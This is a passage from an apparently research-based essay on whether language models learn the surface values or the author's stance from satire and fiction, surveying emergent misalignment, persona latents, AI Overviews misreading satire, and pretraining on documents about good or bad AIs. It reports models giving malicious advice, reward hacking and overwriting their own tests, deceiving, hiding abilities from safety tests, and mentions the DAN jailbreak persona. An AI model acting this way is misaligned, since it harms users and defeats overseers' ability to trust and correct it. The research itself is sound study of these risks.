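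When Veale asked the model to rate how ironic comparisons were, its ratings barely separated those it had written to be ironic from those it had written without any request for irony. In a pair with one from each set, the ironic comparison was rated higher only about 58 percent of the time. Veale also had the model rate how positive and how believable each comparison was. A formula that used these ratings to look for unbelievable praise scored the ironic comparison higher about 81 percent of the time. These two ratings evidently captured most of the information needed to recognise irony, but the model's direct ratings of irony did not reflect it.

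The result is weaker evidence of failure than it appears, because many of the supposedly ironic comparisons were sincere. One called Elon Musk the Tony Stark of real-world innovation, and admiration is the correct reading. GPT-4o mini was also small even by 2024 standards. Still, the experiment shows why writing irony and reading it need separate tests.

Writing tests also come a little closer to showing what a model has absorbed, since the model has to supply the content itself. In *Engagement Undermines Safety*, Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) had six open models complete 10,000 jokes from Reddit. The set-ups were innocuous, but the original punchlines all relied on stereotypes. A scoring program trained on Reddit users' votes rated strongly stereotyped completions as funnier on average than those without stereotypes (0.89 against 0.83), and severely toxic jokes as funnier than harmless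 ones (0.90 against 0.84). A language model rated 81 percent of the strongly stereotyped jokes as hilarious, compared with 69 percent of those without stereotypes.

The researchers then asked two of the models to complete the jokes without being offensive. The share of stereotyped jokes fell from 61 to 52 percent for one model and from 61 to 44 percent for the other, while the share of toxic jokes hardly changed. Dogra and colleagues conclude that the models have partly learned to associate humour with harm, and do not just imitate an offensive style when the prompt invites it. This is plausible and roughly what the surface hypothesis would predict. But the choice of set-ups must have raised the totals, and the measures are rough, since one program classed 71 percent of the ordinary completions as toxic and another only 35 percent.

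For satire, they reanalysed headlines from a 2024 study in which GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a Mistral model had turned serious headlines into satirical ones. About 9 percent of the serious headlines contained stereotypes, compared with 14 to 18 percent of the satirical ones. Human readers had already rated the satire, and stereotypes appeared in 21 percent of the GPT-4 headlines they found funny and 9 percent of the others. The other two models showed smaller differences in the same direction. These percentages come from fewer than 100 headlines per model, and only 13 of GPT-4's contained stereotypes. The toxicity figures are harder to believe, because the rater also classed more than 80 percent of the serious headlines as toxic.

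A program that looks for stereotypes also cannot distinguish a headline that endorses one from a headline that mocks it, and would presumably flag *A Modest Proposal* too. The extra stereotypes in the models' satire could mean that the models had absorbed the surface values of their examples, or that they had learned how satirists expose prejudice by exaggerating it. Someone would have to read the headlines and judge their stance to find out which.

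### Satire that Google repeated as fact

In May 2024, Google introduced AI Overviews, short answers that a language model writes above the search results. A user who asked how many rocks to eat was told that geologists at Berkeley recommended at least one small rock a day (The Journal, 2024). The advice came almost word for word from a 2021 *Onion* headline, according to The A.V. Club's *Google's AI really is that stupid, feeds people answers from The Onion*. The article also mentions an answer that the CIA uses black highlighters, a 2005 *Onion* joke.

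The model encountered the advice to eat rocks without its satirical context, because a geological software company had republished the article on its own site. Google (2024) explained that hardly anyone had written seriously about the question, and that the system had summarised one of the few pages on the subject. Google then made more than a dozen changes, including limiting the use of satire and humour in AI Overviews.

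The problem has continued. In 2025, the BBC's *Google AI presented my April Fools' story as real news* reported that Ben Black, a Welsh journalist, had found one of his pranks in an AI Overview. His 2020 story claimed that the town of Cwmbran held the world record for roundabouts per square kilometre. Black marked it as a joke the same afternoon, but a larger news site copied it anyway.

In June 2026, Dupré reported at least 20 answers from Google's AI Overviews that presented entries from the SCP Foundation, a collaborative horror project whose writers imitate scientific files, as fact (*Google's AI Overviews Feature Is Telling Users That SCP Horror Fiction Entities Are Real*). One entry describes a toaster that makes anyone who mentions it speak as if they were the toaster, and the AI Overview introduced itself as the toaster. The Next Web's *Google's AI is confidently telling people that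 horror fan-fiction monsters are real* (2026) reports that when another outlet repeated the searches, some answers called the entities fictional, so Google may have fixed part of the problem.

The error with the horror stories is harder to excuse than the one with the rocks, because the project's site clearly labels its entries as fiction. The model may not have received that notice, and a fan who searches for an entry by its number may want an answer in the spirit of the story. Even so, such an answer would not help a child who wanted to know whether the monster was real.

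These failures are compatible with GPT-5.6's high scores for explaining satire. In their prompt, Gupta and colleagues told every model that it was an expert at analysing satire and asked what the article was satirising. A search engine has to detect that a page is a joke, sometimes after another site has removed the evidence. The satire test therefore measures how well a model interprets a joke it has been told about, and gives little evidence of whether it would have recognised the joke unprompted.

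### What a good reader may still have absorbed

The Google cases, such as the AI Overview that recommended eating rocks because of an article in *The Onion*, show a model misreading satire in a retrieved page, not absorbing its surface values in training. An AI Overview draws on pages that the search system has just retrieved. The model would probably not have given the same advice without them, and processing them did not change its parameters.

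Good results are just as hard to connect to training. A model that explains Swift's pamphlet perfectly may be repeating what critics have written about it. *SAGE* (2026) describes giving a model either a story without its title and author, or only the title and author. This could show whether the model infers a stance from the text or reproduces it from criticism. Even a model that infers the stance from the text may have learned how to do so from essays about other satires.

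Foster and colleagues came closest to testing the effects of training, by running their benchmark on base models and their post-trained versions. The base models showed little of the competence the benchmark measures, and the post-trained versions showed much more. They suggest that post-training makes linguistic knowledge accessible and usable. If so, a base model may have learned a good deal about irony from pretraining that it cannot express when asked, and GPT-3's poor summaries of de Beauvoir are weak evidence of what it had absorbed.

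But post-training changes many things at once, and both versions of each model were trained on whatever satire was in the pretraining text. None of these benchmarks compares models that differ only in whether they were trained on satire.

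## What is found inside models

The most detailed evidence of how a model represents irony comes from research on emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues first demonstrated this problem in early 2025 by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. Afterwards, the model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used their access to GPT-4o's internal activity to look for the cause. To extend the original result, they generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with good, obviously bad and subtly bad answers. In one example, a user asks about nosebleeds after a sauna. The obviously bad answer recommends more time in the sauna, and the subtly bad one recommends a daily aspirin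 beforehand to thin the blood.

Training on either kind of bad answer made the model broadly misaligned, while training on good answers did not. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme or counterfeiting money.

GPT-4o seems to have had most of what it needed for this misalignment before the fine-tuning. About 120 examples of secure code were enough to remove almost all the misalignment that insecure code had caused. Reinforcement learning also caused misalignment in o3-mini, another OpenAI model, even though this method only scores the model's answers and gives it no bad answers to copy. In its reasoning before answering, o3-mini sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" or DAN, a character users invented to get around ChatGPT's rules.

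### How to read a model's activity

As a language model processes a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that describes such a list as a combination of a few entries from a very large dictionary. Each entry, or *latent*, is a direction in the model's activity that tends to stand for one recognisable thing. In notation close to that of *BLOCK-EM* (2026), if *h* is the model's activity at a token, then

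*h* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ

where *d*ₖ is the direction of latent *k* and *z*ₖ measures how strongly that latent is present. Most of the *z* values are zero. Wang and colleagues' autoencoder has 2.1 million latents, of which 64 are active at any token. They trained it on the activity of the GPT-4o base model as it processed pretraining documents, so the latents describe what the model had learned before post-training.

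They then ran GPT-4o on 44 open-ended prompts, before and after fine-tuning, and calculated how much each latent's average activation changed. They ranked the latents by their average increase across nine models trained on insecure code or obviously bad advice. A latent's number is its place in this ranking.

A latent's activity could rise without affecting behaviour, so the researchers *steered* the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 latents, adding a multiple of the latent's direction to the model's activity at every token. They then adjusted the steering strength for the 40 latents that produced the most misalignment, allowing at most 10 percent of answers to be incoherent, and kept the ten with the strongest effect. Subtracting these ten directions from the misaligned models' activity made the models less misaligned, which is good evidence that the latents help cause the misalignment.

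Finally, Wang and colleagues interpreted each latent from the web documents and chats in which it was most active. They list the ten as follows:

| Latent | Label | Typical text |
|---|---|---|
| #10 | Toxic persona | Toxic speech and dysfunctional relationships |
| #89 | Sarcastic advice | Satirical advice in favour of reckless or unethical schemes |
| #31 | Sarcasm and satire | Reported speech with a sarcastic tone |
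| #55 | Sarcasm in fiction | Sarcastic fan fiction and comic banter |
| #340 | "What not to do" | Sarcastic accounts of the opposite of common sense |
| #274 | Conflict in fiction | Fan fiction from many franchises |
| #401 | Miscellaneous fiction | Narration in mixed genres |
| #249 | Understatement | Stories that play down something significant |
| #269 | Scathing review | Snarky reviews of entertainment and other experiences |
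| #573 | First-person narrative | Reflective prose and dialogue |

Apart from the toxic persona, every latent on the list relates to sarcasm or storytelling. The researchers were looking for whatever made an assistant malicious, and nothing in their method favoured sarcastic texts or stories.

### The texts behind the labels

The toxic persona latent is most active on speech by morally questionable characters, but the people who wrote or published that speech don't necessarily approve of it. One of Wang and colleagues' examples comes from a news report on the Ernies, an Australian award that shames people for sexist remarks. Another reads like a mock history in which Texas reintroduces slavery "for patriotic reasons" using German prisoners of war. A few examples aren't conclusive, but the latent's activity seems to depend on the character who is speaking, whatever the author's attitude.

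The examples for sarcastic advice resemble *A Modest Proposal* in that the speaker in each recommends what the author condemns. In one, a yoga teacher invites the class to let their self-loathing surge and then land on their necks. Another offers lessons from Donald Trump to executives who want a hostile workplace, and a third proposes solving global warming by ignoring it.

Latent #31 is most active where a writer describes someone else's sarcasm, for instance in a political report that describes a politician as "adopting a sarcastic tone". Latent #55 responds to sarcastic lines themselves, such as a designer telling a client who never pays that he would be delighted to draw more logos for nothing. In chats, all three sarcasm latents are most active when a user has told the assistant to be sarcastic.

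### What steering does

GPT-4o answered like a comically evil villain when latent #10 was turned up. When a user asked what religion it would design, it proposed ritual sacrifice and control over followers from childhood. It recommended more illegal acts but did not make more factual errors. Latent #31 could make the model give false answers, and #55 most affected how often its answers were satirical or absurd. Latent #89, for sarcastic advice, ranks second, after the toxic persona, among latents that produce misalignment.

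Researchers have since found similar latents in smaller models. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (Arditi and Chen, 2025) partly replicated the result in Llama and Qwen models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) identified a sarcasm or parody latent that could cause misalignment in each of four open models. Steering with these latents made 9 to 11 percent of answers misaligned, compared with 16 to 62 percent for each model's strongest latent. The 62 percent came from a Gemma 3 latent for users' attempts to put the assistant into an "evil" mode. In three of the models, latents picked at random from those that had risen most averaged 0.2 percent or less.

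Sarcasm is therefore a weaker cause of misalignment than villainy, but suppressing it can still help a good deal. When Vetter and colleagues subtracted a latent for exaggerated sarcastic praise from a Qwen model trained on bad legal advice, its share of misaligned answers fell from 21 to 5 percent. In one trained on bad security advice, it fell from 27 to 12 percent.

### Why obviously bad advice brings out sarcasm

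In Wang and colleagues' experiments, training on obviously bad advice tended to increase the activation of latents #31 and #55, while training on subtly bad advice tended to increase the activation of #249, a latent associated with understatement. Models trained on obviously bad advice also gave more satirical or absurd answers.

The persona selection model, which treats training answers as evidence about the assistant's character, suggests why. Hardly anyone would seriously tell someone with nosebleeds to spend more time in the sauna, so a model might reasonably infer that the writer is joking. The aspirin advice sounds more like it comes from a real adviser who is careless about risk, which would fit a latent for playing things down.

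Wang and colleagues tested part of this explanation by steering the original GPT-4o with the toxic persona latent and measuring how well it then predicted the training answers. The steered model predicted bad advice better than the original did, and almost all the sets of good advice worse. Raising that latent is therefore a direct way for fine-tuning on bad advice to reduce the training loss. They report this test only for the toxic persona latent, so the explanation is plausible but untested for the sarcasm latents.

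Obvious harmfulness can't be the whole explanation, either. Vetter and colleagues used bad advice from which an earlier team had removed the overtly harmful answers. Of about 131,000 latents in Gemma 2, one for sarcastic praise still had the fourth- or fifth-largest increase in all three fields they tried. Perhaps the models have difficulty representing even subtly bad advice as sincere.

### The irony registers, but the advice is still bad

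A separate latent for sarcastic advice suggests that GPT-4o represented the irony in such texts. The yoga parody and a villain's speech both recommend harm, but different latents are most active on them. Wang and colleagues checked whether the latents were duplicates and found that their directions were more similar than those of random latents, but clearly distinct. A model that had learned only which harmful words go together would be less likely to represent them separately.

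However, a latent can track a sarcastic tone without representing what the author believes. To show that latent #89 represents the critique, researchers would need to find that it helps the model infer that the yoga parodist wants readers to protect their necks. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Vetter and colleagues tested this. The latent may instead represent a familiar style, much as some models mistake a sentence for a pun because it is worded like one.

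Even a latent that captured the irony perfectly might not make an assistant safe. Sarcastic advice is bad advice that works as criticism only because readers know the writer doesn't mean it. A user who asks an assistant whether it is safe to scuba dive without training has no reason to expect a joke. If the assistant answers in the satirist's voice, the user gets the surface values without the critique. The stance hypothesis could then be right about what the model learned from satire, even though the assistant behaves as the surface hypothesis predicts.

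It is unclear how often this happened, because the grading hid some of the difference between jokes and sincere malice. The grader could set an answer aside as satirical or absurd, and the researchers then drew a new one. One such answer suggested defending a lawn with cactuses, a bear trap and a hired video-game character. But the grader was told to count a harmful answer as evil even if the model seemed to be joking, so an obvious joke about robbing a bank could get the same mark as a serious suggestion. The marks also don't show whether the model represented its bad advice as true, which other researchers have tested with probes.

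OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) reports that training on bad advice also weakens the latents for ordinary, sincere advice. The latent that weakened most is especially active at the marker that opens each of the assistant's replies. Turning it back up reduced misalignment to below 1 percent in all the misaligned models. Another model, comparing the answers, described them as "clear, neutral, practical advice" with the latent turned up and "creative, abstract, and whimsical" with it turned down.

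Many of the latents that best restored good behaviour caused little bad behaviour when the researchers turned them down. The misaligned assistant seems to have gained a toxic or sarcastic voice and lost some of its usual one. That would help explain why sarcasm does more harm in this assistant than in a chat where the user asks for it, though the researchers did not compare the two.

### Did satire in the training text produce these latents?

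Wang and colleagues' study cannot show whether the latents came from satire. Their autoencoder shows that the latents existed before the fine-tuning, and the examples show which texts activate them. But a latent that responds to satire could have come from other text. For example, GPT-4o might have learned sarcasm mostly from product reviews and forum arguments, and then applied it to satire. The examples also come from public collections of web pages and chats, not from the data OpenAI used to train the autoencoder.

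Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated 23 of the latents that cause misalignment. The documents for the strongest latent in Gemma 3 contained many dark villains, often from role-play or fan sites. The documents for the sarcasm latents had little in common except mockery and irony, and for some latents no topic made up more than a tenth of the top thousand documents. If satire contributed to the sarcasm latents, it was probably one source among many.

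They then tested whether such documents could cause misalignment. Fine-tuning a model on the thousand documents that most activated a latent raised that latent's activation in 21 of 23 cases. For three latents, they also rewrote the documents as answers to suitable questions, keeping the content and tone. No model trained on these answers gave misaligned responses more than 4.6 percent of the time, and the model with the highest rate was incoherent about a third of the time.

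The results changed when GPT-4o mini used the same villain texts only as inspiration for new questions and answers. Gemma 3, fine-tuned on these, remained mostly coherent but gave 10.4 percent misaligned answers, compared with 4.0 percent when the inspiration came from random documents. The content of the villain texts evidently mattered, but it affected the assistant much more once GPT-4o mini had rewritten it as something an assistant might say. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the assistant instead of creating a new one.

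This is mildly reassuring about human-written fiction, but it provides little evidence about satire. None of the three latents in this test was a sarcasm latent, and fine-tuning a finished assistant on a thousand documents is very different from pretraining. Vetter and colleagues also lacked the models' pretraining data and used an open collection instead. They describe the link between documents and latents as only correlational, and they lacked the resources to add or remove such documents during pretraining.

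### Is it a persona at all?

Wang and colleagues found that different bad datasets produced different mixtures of bad behaviour, and that none of the mixtures matched the effect of any one latent. They do not claim that a single villainous persona controls the model. Other researchers doubt that personas are the right explanation.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the effect is ordinary generalisation from the training data. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the average training prompt in the model's internal activity. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to that average tended to get more harmful answers. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ranking. Before fine-tuning, it was about −0.07.

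The form of the training data also affected misalignment. Rewriting bad medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, reduced misalignment by 52.5 percent on average, even though the content stayed the same. No single internal direction explained every case. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing the direction associated with its own misalignment cut misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 percent, but removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised them to 15.3 percent.

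To test the persona explanation, Li and colleagues told the original models to be evil and repeated the distance measurement on a broader set of prompts. If fine-tuning simply switched on an evil persona, the fine-tuned models and the instructed models should behave alike. The average correlation was −0.75 after fine-tuning on insecure code, but only −0.08 with the evil instruction.

The four models differed widely around that average. With the evil instruction, the correlation ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, and for one model, Olmo, it was almost the same as after fine-tuning. An instruction to be evil also applies to every prompt, whereas a persona learned from examples might appear mainly in situations that resemble them. The results are strong evidence against a complete switch to a general evil persona, but a partial switch remains possible. Distance is also better at predicting where bad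 answers will appear than at explaining why bad car advice should lead to bank robbery and not just to more bad advice.

If Li and colleagues are right, any harm from training on satire should be greatest on questions that resemble the satire. An assistant trained on Swift's "A Modest Proposal" would be more likely to treat people as economic burdens when asked about poverty than when asked about nosebleeds. Essays and stories should also affect a chatbot less than mock advice written as questions and answers, which is consistent with what Vetter and colleagues found.

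The training method may also matter. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that training a small set of added parameters, a common method, moved Qwen2.5 towards a misaligned persona, while fine-tuning all of its parameters moved it away. But Wang and colleagues fine-tuned all of GPT-4o's parameters and still saw the toxic persona latent rise, so the Qwen result may not hold for other models.

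*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) proposes that bad fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct and consistent. Models from four families answered a 30-item moral questionnaire as each of 100 characters, ten times per item. After training on insecure code, the models chose extreme answers more often. In GPT-4o, the share of answers at either end of the scale rose from 19 to 73 percent, and to 48 percent after training on secure code.

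Characters also became less consistent when they answered the same question again. The measure of consistency fell by 75 percent on average after training on insecure code and by 60 percent after training on secure code, so most of the loss came from fine-tuning in general. The models showed no detectable loss of general knowledge. Inside one Qwen model, training on insecure code concentrated the differences between characters in fewer directions, mainly in the last layers. At the final layer, the measure of how widely the differences were spread was 10.5 percent lower than in the original model, about 7 percentage points more than the change from secure code.

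Costa and Vicente suggest that the toxic persona latent could reflect this loss of coherence rather than the choice of a dark character. As evidence, they note that the original models rated care and fairness low when they played toxic characters. Most models trained on insecure code rated nearly everything high when they answered as themselves, which doesn't look like how a villain would answer. But a loss of coherence would not easily explain why turning up one latent makes GPT-4o speak as such a recognisable villain. The two explanations are compatible, as Costa and Vicente acknowledge, because a model could both favour darker characters and become worse at telling characters apart.

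Such a collapse might especially damage a model's understanding of irony, since a reader of Swift has to distinguish the planner from the satirist. A model that lost some of that ability might also become worse at recognising unreliable narrators. Costa and Vicente did not test this, but researchers could by giving a model the same reading test before and after training it on insecure code.

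## Training on documents that describe how AIs behave

Vetter and colleagues could not add documents to a model's pretraining or remove them, but other researchers have done so with writing about AI systems. Their experiments test whether training on descriptions of a character makes an assistant behave like that character. The worry about satire depends on this effect, but the experiments do not test satire directly because hardly any of the writing is ironic.

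### Documents about whether Claude cheats

In reinforcement learning, *reward hacking* means getting a high score without doing what the developer wanted, for example by tampering with the program that checks the model's code. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Anthropic's models would do this more after training on documents that merely discuss it.

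Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote two sets of fictional documents in the style of ordinary pretraining text. In the first set, Claude "will ALWAYS reward hack when given the chance", and cheating is the most efficient way to earn reward. In the second, Claude never cheats, and the most efficient way to earn reward is to do what the user intends. Neither set contains examples of cheating for a model to copy. The "always" set had 149.9 million tokens and the "never" set had 92.3 million, and each model was trained on its set three times. The difference in size probably matters little, since most of the change in behaviour came within the first 59 million tokens.

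Hu and colleagues tested base models of several sizes, plus a base version of Claude Haiku, with requests that nudged them towards cheating. One request asked for a highly persuasive review of a phone, and an answer counted as cheating if it exaggerated the phone's features or played down its faults. In the largest model, cheating rose from 4.7 to 9.1 percent of answers after the "always" documents and fell to 3.5 percent after the "never" documents. In Haiku, it rose from 4.1 to 7.2 percent or fell to 2.9 percent. One of the larger models did not cheat more after the "always" documents, which the researchers could not explain. The smallest model, which often strayed from the task, did not cheat less after the "never" documents.

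These changes are small, and another model judged the answers by rather loose criteria, but they are evidence against the simplest form of the surface hypothesis. Both sets of documents use words about reward hacking and machine learning about equally often. If the models had learned only to associate "Claude" with "reward hacking", both sets should have made cheating more common. The two sets had opposite effects in most of the models, so the models must have learned something about what the documents claimed.

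The effect on the models' reasoning was less clear-cut. Before answering, each model wrote notes in a scratchpad that the instructions described as hidden from oversight. In the largest model, the share of notes that reasoned about how to earn reward rose from 0.5 to 7.3 percent after the "always" documents, but it also rose to 2.2 percent after the "never" documents. Hu and colleagues suggest that this second rise occurred because some of the "never" documents discuss maximising reward in order to argue that honest work is the best way to do it. A model that reasons about reward and then does the task properly is behaving as those documents describe. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the model absorbed the topic and missed the denial. Even so, the result should worry anyone who writes stories to improve a model's behaviour, because the model may pick up a habit of thought that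 the writer included only to support the moral.

Later training removed most of the harm. The researchers first gave Haiku minimal reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct formatting, so that the documents' effects would still show. At that stage, the model trained on the "always" documents was more deceptive and more likely to echo a user's political views. It also tried to overwrite the tests for its own code in 0.09 percent of cases, compared with 0.02 percent for a model that had not seen the documents.

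They then tried methods closer to Anthropic's real post-training, either supervised training on example dialogues or reinforcement learning for helpful, honest and harmless answers. All of these methods brought test tampering to roughly zero. They also removed the increase in deception, except in one version of the reinforcement learning, where deceptive reasoning still rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percent. Slight increases in ordinary reward hacking remained, some too small to distinguish from chance. The benefit of the "never" documents persisted after reinforcement learning but not after supervised training.

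The documents may also have an effect that appears only when later training rewards cheating. After supervised training for helpfulness, all the models showed very little reward-seeking reasoning. Hu and colleagues then trained them further in an artificial environment that rewarded cheating. All of them began to cheat more, but those trained earlier on the "always" documents reasoned about reward much more often than the rest.

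A novel or a satire in a real pretraining corpus would have a much weaker influence than the documents Hu and colleagues used. They added more than 90 million tokens of text that repeated the same few claims, all at the very end of pretraining, and they describe the results as preliminary.

### Pretraining with better and worse AIs

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran a larger experiment that controlled what models learned about AI from the start of training. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of *midtraining*, a final stretch of pretraining on longer and better documents. Each model cost about $35,000.

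The researchers trained one model on the ordinary data and another on the same data with nearly everything about AI filtered out. The filter removed any document that named an AI company or a fictional machine such as HAL 9000, and any that mentioned a robot or other intelligent machine along with a word like "kills" or "deceives". This amounted to 9.3 percent of the pretraining documents. The researchers trained two more models on the ordinary data plus invented documents about AIs, which made up about 1 percent of the total. The AIs behaved well in one model's invented documents and badly in the other's.

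To measure the effect, Tice and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on essays, podcasts and a textbook about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and lists an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, an AI designing its successor can either give the successor the developers' goals or make it secretly loyal to the AI's own values. The model being tested answers as an AI, so the test shows how it predicts an AI would act.

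For each of the 2,671 questions based on essays and podcasts, language models wrote roughly 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation chose well and about as many in which it chose badly. The documents include invented research papers, news reports, lectures, textbook chapters, film synopses and passages of science fiction. Each explains what the AI did, why, and why it rejected the alternative. The 1,503 questions from the textbook had no matching documents, so they test whether the effect extends to situations the documents did not cover.

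The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to the questions that had matching documents. Guessing would give 50%. The last two columns show the same models after post-training, first without a system prompt and then with one describing the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| Training data | Base model | Post-trained | Post-trained, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 35 | 34 |
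| Filtered | 31 | 31 | 28 |
| Bad AIs throughout | 51 | 27 | 21 |
| Bad AIs in midtraining only | 67 | 45 | 42 |
| Bad AIs at the very end | 74 | 46 | 43 |
| Good AIs throughout | 9 | 13 | 9 |
| Good AIs in midtraining only | 6 | 24 | 14 |
| Good AIs at the very end | 1 | 15 | 9 |

Documents about well-behaved AIs had by far the largest effect among the four main models, cutting misaligned answers from 45 to 9 percent. Misaligned answers to the textbook questions also fell, from 40 to 6 percent, so the model had not simply memorised answers. Documents about badly behaved AIs made little difference when spread throughout training, and none on the textbook questions. When Tice and colleagues added them only at the end, misaligned answers rose to 74 percent, and to 68 percent on the textbook questions.

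The result for filtering is harder to interpret. The ordinary model's score of 45 percent is close to chance, and that model was also the most inclined to choose answers by their position in the list. Tice and colleagues asked every question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score 50 percent. Some of the gap between the ordinary and filtered models may therefore come from how they handle multiple-choice questions, though this could not explain scores of 74 or 1 percent.

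Post-training narrowed the differences but did not remove them. All the models went through the same post-training, first on about two million example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. With the helpful, honest and harmless prompt, the model trained throughout on documents about good AIs gave 9 percent misaligned answers, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. Without the prompt, the first model's rate of misaligned answers rose slightly, from 9 percent before post-training to 13 percent after. Tice and colleagues attribute this to safety examples that dealt mostly with dangerous requests and toxic language, and hardly at all with AIs deceiving people or seeking power.

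After post-training, the model that had trained on documents about bad AIs throughout surprisingly behaved better than the ordinary model, giving misaligned answers 27 percent of the time rather than 35. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct gives a model a clearer representation of it, which post-training can then suppress more easily. Earlier research on toxic text is consistent with this explanation. But the model's rate of misaligned answers had already started to fall during midtraining, while it was still training on the documents about bad AIs, and the researchers have no explanation for that. They trained only one model of each kind, so the result may be partly due to chance.

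OLMo 2, a publicly available model of about the same size from the Allen Institute for AI, gave misaligned answers 8 percent of the time with the same prompt, without training on any of these documents. Its training data and post-training were different, so the comparison is loose, but a model can evidently reach a low rate of misaligned answers without special documents.

Training on documents about well-behaved AIs also did not protect models from emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues trained their four main models further on bad medical, financial or sports advice, and all of them became broadly misaligned. The model trained on documents about good AIs recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. By contrast, after harmless further training on about 730 million tokens of quiz questions and Python exercises, each model kept roughly the level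 of misalignment it had after post-training.

The documents changed the models' wider personality less than their answers about AI safety. Before post-training, the model trained on documents about good AIs scored lower than the ordinary model on questionnaires for psychopathy and manipulativeness, but post-training removed most of the difference. Broader traits such as openness and extraversion hardly changed. Training on the documents about good AIs also lowered average scores on seven tests of ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

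### Five thousand novels and an invented helper

Most of these documents resemble reports. If a model can learn good behaviour from reports about good AIs, it might also learn it from novels, which are closer to the fiction that first raised the worry about surface values. Aaron Silverbook's project Hyperstition AI produced 5,000 novel-length works to test this idea. They retell the plots of older books and add an AI. In the new *Huckleberry Finn*, Huck has a helpful AI companion who never turns evil.

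Silverbook borrowed the plots because language models are bad at ending stories at the right point. They lose track of the plot threads they have opened, and the story drifts. For the first 2,000 or so novels, chatbots summarised popular fiction beat by beat. Most of the other plots came from a public collection of summaries. Each novel also had to include three random tropes from the website TV Tropes.

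The next project was a set of stories about an invented being, a kind of helper angel that loves humanity and keeps to Anthropic's published principles for Claude even under pressure. The plan was to train a model on the stories and then tell it that it was one of these beings, so that the stories would not compete with everything people have already written about AI. Silverbook first chose an obscure symbol as the being's name, but a reader pointed out that some Reddit users already gave it a vaguely mystical meaning. Geodesic Research, the Cambridge group behind *Alignment Pretraining*, therefore planned to use a new token that appears nowhere else in the training data. Silverbook did not really expect the experiment to work, but thought it was cheap enough to try.

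Tice and colleagues tested both collections by adding them to midtraining, on top of filtered data. They used 5,219 of the novels (about 880 million tokens) and 28,872 stories about the invented being (about 346 million tokens). Both did much worse than the documents written to match the test questions. The one encouraging result was that the model, when told it was the invented being, gave fewer misaligned answers than the ordinary model. Since filtering alone had also reduced misaligned answers, this comparison does not show how much the stories contributed.

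The weak result may have several causes. Most of a novel is about scenery, plot and other people, and the virtuous AI is often not the main character. The test questions are set in laboratories and data centres, while the stories mostly take place far from them, and a small model may not connect loyalty to Huck with accepting a shutdown. The reports had almost the same subject as the test. Tice and colleagues would like to see stories and reports generated from the same situations, which would show whether fiction itself is the problem.

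The result is mildly reassuring about human fiction. If thousands of novels written to improve a model's character barely affect its answers, a few novels with bad characters may not do much either. But good and bad examples might not have equal effects. The test's questions are also only about AIs, so it would not detect a model whose attitude to the poor had moved a little closer to that of Swift's planner.

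### What AIs do and what the author thinks of it

These experiments vary how AIs behave in a text far more than they vary whether the author approves. The AI companion in the new *Huckleberry Finn* behaves well, and the novel presents it as good, so a model would improve whether it absorbed the surface values or the author's stance. The same is true of the documents in which Claude never cheats. To tell which of the two a model absorbs, researchers need documents in which an AI behaves badly and the author disapproves.

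Some of the bad-AI documents in *Alignment Pretraining* come close, though by accident. The instructions for writing them covered the AI's action and its reasons but not approval or blame, and the language models that wrote them took different attitudes. A textbook chapter about an AI that hides its abilities during a safety test has "A Cautionary Case Study" in its title and opens with a statement that it isn't meant to endorse deception. A film synopsis about an AI that conceals part of its reasoning presents this as a reasonable judgement made for the greater good. In a thriller passage, a machine called Nysa decides to seem less capable than it is, and the narration is plainly sympathetic.

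Training on this mixture increased misaligned answers, so any disapproval it contained did not reverse the effect. This is weak evidence for the surface hypothesis, because Tice and colleagues did not test the cautionary documents separately. The textbook chapter also contains only a sentence or two of disapproval before it explains at length why deception would be rational.

Many of the documents about good AIs describe a bad option in detail. In one science fiction passage, an AI that has escaped human control runs simulations of how to secure its position and assert dominance, then drops the idea and decides to reflect on its purpose. Models trained on these documents still became much better behaved, so, as with the documents about Claude, the presence of bad ideas did not by itself determine the outcome. But here the character rejects the bad idea, so the model did not need to distinguish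 the character's values from the author's.

Condemnation may also have less effect on what a model learns from writing about AI, because a warning that AIs will deceive their makers is also a prediction that they will. Essays and films that condemn dangerous machines could therefore make an assistant worse even if the stance hypothesis is true. Swift's pamphlet carries less of this risk because it contains no predictions about AI behavior.

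For the same reason, removing real writing about AI from the training data gives little evidence about satire. Much of that writing criticizes the machines it describes, and the model trained on the filtered data gave fewer misaligned answers than the ordinary one. That may be because its training data contained fewer predictions of bad conduct, regardless of what it had learned about the writers' attitudes. The filter also removed much neutral writing, including a podcast transcript and a news report about military ethics.

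### Adding the condemnation

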